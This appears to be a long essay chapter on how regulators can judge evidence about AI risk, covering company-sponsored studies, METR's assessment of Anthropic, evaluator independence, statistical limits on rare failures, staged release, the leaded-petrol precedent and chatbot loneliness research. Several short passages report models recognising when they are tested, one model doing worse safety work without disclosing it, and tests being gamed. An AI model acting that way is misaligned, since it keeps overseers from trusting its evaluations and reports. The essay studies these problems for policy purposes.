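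Another method is to reanalyse somebody else's data. After government scientists linked low levels of benzene to leukaemia, the American Petroleum Institute hired a firm called ChemRisk, which argued that the workers studied had breathed far more benzene than the scientists had estimated. That would mean only high levels were dangerous. But exposure at the levels ChemRisk estimated would have poisoned many of the workers, so the study was of little use.

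Michaels fought these firms as a regulator, so he is hardly neutral, and scientists sometimes have good reasons to question a study. But it is hard for a regulator to tell an honest sceptic from a company that wants to delay a rule, because both ask for more certainty in the same terms.

Doubt helps a company most when its critics have the burden of proof. If the company has the burden, doubt keeps its product off the market, so the company has more reason to produce false reassurance. Antidepressant makers, for example, had to show that their drugs worked, and most of the trials missing from the journals were failures. A rule that puts the burden on AI developers should therefore guard mainly against easy tests and missing results.

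### The case for using sponsored studies

Company studies are often technically sound. Cochrane's 2012 review found no difference between industry-funded and other trials in the usual signs of a badly run trial. The 2017 update found that sponsored trials were, if anything, better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. Drug companies have the money to run large trials properly, and they know that the FDA will go through the data.

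Companies may also get favorable results more often because they choose more promising products to test. Cochrane suggested that part of the gap instead came from sponsored papers whose conclusions weren't supported by their own data. A reader who has the data can correct for that.

Michaels thinks readers should discard literature reviews by conflicted scientists whom a company has hired to delay regulation or win a lawsuit. Applying that rule to every sponsored study would be a mistake for AI, because only the developer can produce some of the evidence. A regulator that ignored the safety tests it required developers to submit would learn nothing from them. But checks of technical quality only assess how well a study answers its question, so a flawless trial that used the wrong comparison would pass them and still mislead people.

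### Company money in AI research

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science departments at four leading universities in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. That doesn't show that the money changed anyone's results. No one seems to have compared AI safety tests the way Cochrane compared thousands of trials.

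In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of its problems and answers. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and nobody has shown that it did, but outsiders had been judging the score without knowing that OpenAI had commissioned the test.

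Much of the debate about fixing this concerns auditors who would verify companies' safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the focus on verification is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, a company may report good scores on alignment tests when its training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much as possible of the basis for their conclusions.

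She gives several reasons. Competitors could copy a safety method that works, since they learn about one another's work mostly from publications. Scientists outside the companies, who would lose from a catastrophe but gain far less from faster progress, could join the debate. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

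Cotra works at METR, an independent evaluator, but she was not writing on its behalf. She accepts that investigators can't publish everything. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts and code. She wants developers to bear a burden of production that they can meet only by making their evidence public. Six weeks later, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that fell well short of that standard.

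### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included fifteen interviews. According to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also provided data on computing power and other training metrics, test scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

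METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

| Evidence | What the public got |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined score on many benchmarks | Growth 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
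| The same scores under other reasonable assumptions | Anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast |
| Scores for all developers' models together | 1.4 times as fast |
| Key intermediate measures of progress | Redacted |
| Estimates of progress in algorithms | Redacted |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Redacted |

A reader could not tell from the published scores alone whether progress had barely changed or almost tripled. METR had other evidence, but readers have to trust its judgment about what that evidence meant.

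Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

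METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up research. That conclusion drew on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

The August report shows why access matters. In public, Anthropic said the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two. The public statement was a fair account of the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which matters when a safety threshold is exactly two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section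 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions mattered to the conclusions only in a few places, which METR pointed out. The later assessment of Anthropic went much deeper into commercial secrets, so the company had more to remove.

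British MPs then asked for the full version. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the material could help other developers move faster. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's findings and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

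Byrne's distinction seems right. A confidential copy would let someone other than the developer and its chosen evaluator check METR's reasoning, although outside scientists still could not.

### Who picks the evaluator, and who pays

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite. A law could change that in several ways.

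| Remedy | What the developer can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the evaluator | Pick a friendly one | Limit what the evaluator sees |
| Developers pay into a shared fund | Stop paying a critical evaluator | Lobby over the fund's budget |
| Developers register test plans in advance | Hide a failed test or move the pass mark | Register an easy test |
| Evaluators get a legal right of access | Refuse to hand over existing data | Avoid collecting awkward data |
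| The law punishes withholding | Hide a bad result cheaply | Hope that nobody finds out |

The best evidence for assigning evaluators comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories they audited polluted less.

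The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each one helped. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than measurements of an AI model, because two competent teams may disagree about what to measure in a model. But the experiment shows that people in the same profession can give much more honest answers when those they check no longer choose and pay them.

Michaels wants companies to pay for studies without any say over the questions, the investigators, the methods or the reporting. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, comes fairly close, since the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding. Industry had attacked two studies linking fine particles to early death, and in 2000 the institute reanalysed them and broadly confirmed their findings. Excluding an AI developer altogether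 would be harder, because its engineers may be the only people who know how to get the best performance out of a new model.

Registering a test plan in advance helps even when researchers are honest. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other things changed over the period, but some of the earlier successes probably came from choosing the outcome after seeing the data. Registration suits a test with a pass mark better than it suits the open-ended investigation Cotra wants, because nobody can list in advance every danger they might find. A regulator could require registration for the pass mark and leave investigators free to look for anything else.

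A right of access would have helped METR most. If a regulator assigned the evaluator and the developer were legally required to admit it, the evaluator would not have to worry about being excluded from later evaluations. Legislators would still have to decide who could see the evidence afterwards, and pending bills differ on how independent evaluators must be.

Access to a developer's evidence only works if hiding results is expensive. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million for failing to report what it knew about the risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. That was a small penalty for a company with billions of dollars in sales. If hiding a result is worth $100 million and the authorities catch one company in five, the fine has to exceed $500 million before companies lose money, on average, by hiding it. An easier remedy is to let the regulator assume that the model failed a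 test if the developer withholds the result without a good reason.

### Making a developer stake money on the result

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules under which any developer that knows its model breaks the rules should expect to lose money by applying, whereas the remedies above all try to make the evidence more trustworthy. The developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that caps its earnings and whose value depends on how the model does on a test.

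Suppose the fee is $15 million, and a developer that passes may earn up to $250 million, while one that fails earns nothing.

| Model | Chance of passing | Expected earnings | Expected result after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 80% | $200 million | $185 million gain |
| Non-compliant | 5% | $12.5 million | $2.5 million loss |
| Non-compliant, with a weaker test | 10% | $25 million | $10 million gain |

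A developer that knows its model is non-compliant is better off not submitting it for testing if the chance of passing is below 6%, which is the fee divided by the cap. In general, the regulator has to keep every non-compliant model's chance of passing at or below that ratio. If it can't make the test strict enough, it can raise the fee or lower the cap.

Drug trials already work a little like this. If a trial costs $50 million and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect to profit from the trial only if approval is worth more than $2 billion.

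In another version, the developer bets on each test result as it arrives, and the licence gains or loses value with each bet instead of depending on a single pass or fail. Singh and colleagues tried a version of this on two programs that classified birds in photographs as land birds or water birds. One program broke the imagined regulator's rules by relying heavily on the background, such as water behind a duck. The fee was 15 units, and the licence's value was capped at 250. The compliant program's licence reached the cap, while the other program never earned back its fee.

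The scheme has a mathematical condition. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out every non-compliant developer and still attract every compliant one only if the non-compliant results form a "credal set". The main requirement is that any random mixture of two non-compliant models must also count as non-compliant. (The set must also be closed, which means that it includes its own boundary.)

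Many ordinary checklists fail this condition. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse at least 80% of requests for help with viruses and at least 80% of requests for help with hacking. One model refuses 95% of the virus requests but only 70% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. A developer that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 82.5% of both kinds and pass, without improving either model. The mixture might be worse in practice, because an attacker who gets a refusal can keep asking until the request reaches the model more likely to answer it.

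The regulator could ban all such mixtures, but that would also turn away some developers whose single model gets the same scores honestly. Or it could set a limit on a weighted average of the two scores, which satisfies the condition but lets a good score on hacking offset a poor one on viruses.

The scheme also assumes that developers are rational and know whether their models comply. If a developer thinks its model has an even chance of complying, its chance of passing in the example is 42.5%, and it can expect to earn about $106 million for its $15 million fee. It will therefore apply, and the regulator will depend entirely on the test. Such uncertainty may be usual for frontier AI, since Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read much of the evidence they showed METR.

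The fees would also be very large. If passing were worth $100 billion to a frontier developer, a 6% ratio would mean a fee of $6 billion, which few newcomers could pay even if their models were safe. A developer might also gain from a release in ways that a cap on sales can't limit, such as a higher share price or a lead over its rivals, and it could use a model internally without applying.

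## What testing can show about rare, severe harms

When an honest evaluator with full access tests an AI model and finds nothing wrong, the result is better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. A few hundred tests without a failure are good evidence that the model fails less often than one time in ten, but they show almost nothing about failures that happen one time in a million.

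### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a model fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A clean record in *n* trials therefore gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about

3 / *n*.

If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such test runs would have produced at least one failure. The same calculation gives the 2% poisoning rate that the 1926 study of leaded petrol could not rule out.

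Drug companies use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators require it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated in advance that if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000.

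| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Even after three million clean trials, a popular model could still fail a thousand times a day. If each trial takes an AI agent an hour, 1,000 copies running continuously would need about four months to complete that many. Evaluators also have to recognise failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any "zero events" claim how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If an evaluator's checks catch only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

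A critic has an easier task than a developer in one respect, because a single failure can be enough to show that a model breaks a rule. Suppose the rule allows one failure in a million, and someone runs 10,000 tests. One failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above about five in a million. But if the true rate is one in 100,000, ten times the limit, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing any failure in 10,000 tests. If there were no failures, the critic would have no evidence of a violation, and the developer could show only, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 300 in a million. Neither side could prove its case, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

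### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft makers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Catastrophic failures in civil airliners must occur less than once per billion hours of operation. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that nobody could show, with the methods of the time, that complex software was this reliable.

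Their main argument starts with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the program has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. To give it even odds of running for another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years. Developers can run many copies at once, but this helps only if the tests resemble real use.

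Fixing faults as they appear leaves the rare ones in place, because the common ones show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a long clean run after the last repair before they can trust the system. An AI developer that retrains a model after a failed test has the same problem, since the earlier clean results came from a slightly different model.

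A good track record gives only limited confidence that the next release will be safe. If a company's method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). A developer that has released eight models without a disaster could therefore claim a 90% chance of avoiding one with the next. Mathematical proof can be much stronger, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining test results with evidence about how a company built the software. They found that this gave more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

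### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. If their death rate were the same as for human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

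Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own count, its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. In a separate check for an American insurers' research group, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) read the reports of individual crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers.

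This is strong evidence that the cars are safer on the streets where they operate. It is weaker evidence about deaths alone, because Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo gathered most of this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads, so it would probably not exist yet if a regulator had demanded 275 million miles without a death before letting the public ride.

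### Why AI models are harder to test

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and representative of real use. Testers can roughly meet both conditions for a car, because other drivers are not trying to make it crash. But some users of an AI model are trying to make it fail. A request that gets past the model's safeguards may occur only once in a billion ordinary requests, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online.

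*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to the form of harmful requests switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. A million test questions built from 100 templates may therefore provide a lot of evidence about how a model handles those templates but little about how it handles other requests. Conditions also change after the test, for instance when a company connects a chatbot to email or lets it work unattended for days.

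A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that when OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo tested a method for reducing deception in 2025, the models often recognised that they were being tested, which made the results hard to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

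If a model can tell it is being tested in 99.9% of three million tests, and behaves well whenever it can tell, only the other 3,000 tests show how it normally behaves. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. A developer that relies on tests that found no failures should therefore have to show how often the model could tell it was being tested.

### The trial with 153 novices

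Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what people can do with a model instead of how it answers test questions, as Hong and colleagues did. Their participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that ranged from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

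Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for far higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

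The trial does give good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not let most novices do this work in eight weeks. Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate under those conditions is unlikely to be above about 13%. A regulator could use this result to judge whether AI made amateurs reliably competent, but not whether it doubled their chances of success.

The intermediate steps were more informative because more people reached them. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the later tasks. These results suggest that AI helped somewhat, although the analysis of individual steps was exploratory.

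These results do not transfer easily to later models. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, and the results came out six months after the last session. The older models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may get better at using them. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to set up. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

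A developer that cites the trial in defence of a newer model should at least have to show that the model still makes the mistakes that held the participants back. Checking this is much cheaper than running another eight-week trial. If the newer model gets the sequences right, the old result is no longer very reassuring, and the developer needs new evidence.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

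Levy and Perl want to replace vague assurances about AI with a certificate that a system's failure rate is below a stated number. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it applies to. Then the developer shows by sampling that the system meets the limit, without having to reveal how it works inside. Anyone who repeats the test can confirm or overturn the certificate.

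Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake. A program makes many slightly altered copies of a picture of a pedestrian, adding glare, scratches or noise. For each copy, it records the highest confidence score the system gives any wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the tail to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The program repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

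The bell curve lets the method estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, but it is also the method's main weakness. A curve can fit ordinary results well and still be badly wrong in the tail. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve when someone adds typing errors to the text, in which case the formal guarantee no longer holds. They note that in one check the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is good enough for many purposes, but their example sets a limit of one failure in a billion, and an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times that limit.

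The margin of error causes even more trouble. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an average can stray from the true value, a margin of *δ* with a 1% chance of being wrong requires ln(100) / (2*δ*²) samples. A margin of 1% needs only about 23,000 pictures, but a margin of one in a billion needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take some 73,000 years to test at a million a second. Formulas designed for rare events reduce this to about 4.6 billion if none fails, but a developer would still have to find that many independent and representative pictures.

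The example also compares a limit per hour with a failure rate per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so the failure rate per hour could be far higher than the rate per picture. Levy and Perl describe the example as a proof of concept and don't report a measured result for the brake.

The proposed certificate would suit a narrow system with a modest limit and well-understood conditions, but not the worst risks from frontier AI, partly because it deliberately excludes attacks. The best part of the proposal is probably the first stage, because it requires the authority to publish the acceptable failure rate before anyone knows who will pass.

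### Evidence from smaller failures

When a disaster is too rare to measure directly, testers may be able to measure something more common that comes before it. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles would be enough to test self-driving cars for crashes and injuries, which are far more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes for this reason. Driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that stop most crashes from killing anyone, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths.

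The same approach could work for an AI model's filters. Suppose one in 1,000 breaches of the filters leads to serious harm. A developer could then use 30,000 trials without a breach to show that breaches happen less than once in 10,000 attempts, and therefore that serious harm happens less than once in 10 million. Showing this directly would take 30 million trials. But if one breach in ten actually leads to serious harm, the true limit is 100 times higher.

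For cars, researchers can work out this link from accident records, which show about 170 reported crashes for every death. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so the developer has to argue for the link. It might point out that someone who gets past the filters still needs a laboratory and practical skill to cause a catastrophe. That argument gets weaker as models become better at teaching the skill.

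### Limited exposure and staged release

A developer can also limit how much a model is used, which leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. If the model fails less than once per million uses, 10,000 vetted customers who each use it ten times a day will see at most about one failure every ten days, compared with up to a thousand a day at a billion daily uses. Limiting use gives people time to respond to one failure before the next, though it doesn't make any one failure less severe.

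Staged release increases the exposure as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests how fast that should happen. After *t*₀ uses without a failure, an observer with no other information should put the chance of a further *t* uses without one at *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). For a model that has completed 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, this gives:

| Further tasks in the next stage | Chance of no serious failure |
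|---|---|
| 500 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 10% |
| 990,000 | 1% |

A clean trial with a small group of customers is therefore poor evidence that a release to everyone will also go well. These figures are too pessimistic if there are other good reasons to trust the model. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later message to the same mailing list, makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation, since nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. It adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that people's final confidence depends heavily on their initial confidence. A developer that wants to expand a hundredfold in one step should have to give its other reasons for trusting the model, for instance in its safety case.

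Early stages can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a small group inside the company used a model built for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and added closer monitoring before restoring limited access. This is the company's own account, but it had little reason to invent a failure of its own tests.

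The OpenAI case went well because the first failures were small enough to learn from. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the first serious failure could be an epidemic, and the model could pass every stage of its release before that happened. A regulator would therefore have to judge each stage by smaller failures, such as how often hired specialists get past the filters, and decide before the release how many such failures would stop the next stage.

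## Harms that appear late or are spread thinly

Staged release depends on someone noticing failures when they happen. If a chatbot slightly weakened its users' friendships over five years, there might be no failure to notice, because each conversation could look harmless.

Leaded petrol did harm that appeared late and was spread thinly. Children took in the lead years before the effects showed at school, and poverty or poor teaching could have the same effects. Researchers had no lead-free children to compare them with, because everybody had some lead in their bodies, as Clair Patterson had found. A typical child lost only a few IQ points, too few for a parent or doctor to notice.

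A test before sale would have missed the IQ loss from leaded petrol. About 520 children in each of two groups would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.6 IQ points. But one group would have had to breathe leaded exhaust for years while the other breathed none, and the fuel would have had to stay off the market until the children were old enough for the tests. A lawsuit would have failed too, because no child could show that she would otherwise have scored higher, or identify whose petrol was responsible.

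### How researchers measured the damage from lead

Nobody had convincing evidence that relatively low exposures to lead reduced children's IQ until 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. By then leaded petrol had been on sale for 56 years.

The evidence came from Herbert Needleman. At a Philadelphia clinic, he had met a teenager who struggled with words, and he wondered how many such children had undiagnosed lead poisoning. He needed a record of past exposure. Blood mostly shows recent exposure, and although lead builds up in bone, he could not reasonably take bone samples from healthy children. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, he used baby teeth instead, since they store lead and children shed them anyway. In a first study of 109 teeth, those from inner-city Philadelphia contained nearly five times as much lead as those from the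 suburbs.

Needleman then collected teeth from more than 2,100 young schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) compared 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low ones. The high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of language and attention. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers also rated the behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth he analysed, and problems were more common among children with higher lead levels.

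This was still an observational study, so a variable it didn't account for might have been responsible for the result. But it showed that a harm could be real and measurable even though no doctor would have diagnosed any of the children with lead poisoning.

Further evidence came from a US health survey that measured blood lead in a nationally representative sample. Between February 1976 and February 1980, the average fell by 37%, from about 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. The fall closely followed the decline in petrol lead, and changes in paint or diet were unlikely to explain it. Everyone was exposed, but because exposure was changing, researchers could compare the same population at different times. The timing was partly luck, since a survey that started in 1980 would have missed the fall.

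McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the total IQ loss from lead among Americans alive in 2015. They sorted these people into seven bands by the lead in their blood as small children, multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss expected at that level, and added up the results.

| Born | People alive in 2015 | Average loss in IQ points | Total loss |
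|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 to 1965 | 22.4 million | 4.8 | 107 million |
| 1966 to 1970 | 20.8 million | 5.9 | 123 million |
| 1971 to 1975 | 20.3 million | 5.7 | 116 million |
| Whole population | 318 million | 2.6 | 824 million |

The total covers lead from all sources, although petrol was the main one for most of the period. It is also less certain than it looks, because McFarland and colleagues had no national blood data from before 1976 and predicted earlier levels from petrol sales. Nobody at the time had measured blood lead in the three worst-affected groups in the table.

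The estimate of IQ loss per unit of lead came from an analysis that pooled seven studies. Ernhart (2006), who had supplied some of the data, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* that the analysis used the blood measurement most strongly linked to IQ, and that other factors it had not controlled for well might explain part of this link. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* that they had chosen that measurement in advance, with Ernhart's agreement. Even if other factors explained half the effect, the total loss would still be over 400 million IQ points.

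Researchers often call such effects "clinically insignificant". Holtcamp (2012) points out in *Brain Tax* that this description applies to one child, not to a population. On the usual IQ scale, about 2.3% of people score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability. If everyone lost 5.9 points, that share would rise to 5.4%. Among the 20.8 million people born from 1966 to 1970, that is about 650,000 more people below the threshold.

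### What the equivalent would be for AI

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that some harms from AI will build up from low doses, as harms from those chemicals do, and that nobody will be able to identify the individual victims. Its example is a hiring program that consistently ranks certain candidates slightly lower. A candidate who keeps coming fourth instead of third may never suspect the program, whereas an outright rejection is easy to see.

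Baby teeth record a child's exposure to lead. The closest equivalent for AI is a chat log, which records how much somebody used a model and for what. The log is a much better record, but the developer owns it. It also measures only exposure, so to study harm, researchers would have to link it to outcomes such as exam results or answers to a loneliness survey.

Researchers would also need a comparison group. Surveys from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 show what people were like without chatbots, but the pandemic and social media were changing people's lives around the same time. People who still avoid AI may differ from users in age, income and much else. The essay adds that a chemical stays the same while researchers study it, whereas AI models keep changing.

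### Chatbots and mental health

Loneliness and poor mental health are among the few diffuse harms of AI that researchers have studied with experiments. The results depend on the kind of chatbot and on what people would have done instead of using it.

The evidence of benefit is strongest for therapy chatbots. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) describes a trial in which Heinz and colleagues gave 210 adults with those problems either a chatbot or a place on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group, but a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it know they are getting no help.

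Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, have less consistent results. An app company's page, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), reports that in experiments a short session eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. But SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with nearly 300 new university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some talked to a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Both findings could be right, since a chat may ease loneliness briefly without changing how lonely someone is two weeks later.

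The evidence in older people is too weak to show whether AI agents reduce loneliness or increase it. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials of chatbots and robots, with 190 participants, and estimated that they reduced loneliness by 0.67 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). But the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23.

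Longer studies of ordinary use suggest more harm from chatbots. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which using social chatbots predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. However, participants chose how much to use it, and no group went without it.

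Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely (an effect of −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had asked other people for help while they were without it.

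This experiment is probably the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use makes people lonelier, but it isn't conclusive. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who agree to give up AI for two weeks may expect to feel better. The experiment also measured what happened when people stopped using AI, which may not be the reverse of what happened when they started.

Small effects could still matter a great deal. If AI use raised everyone's loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share of people above the level that 10% now exceed would rise to about 11.9%. Among a billion users, that would be about 19 million more very lonely people. Most trials are far too small to detect such a change. For example, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that divided 185 adults among three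 groups, enough to reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation.

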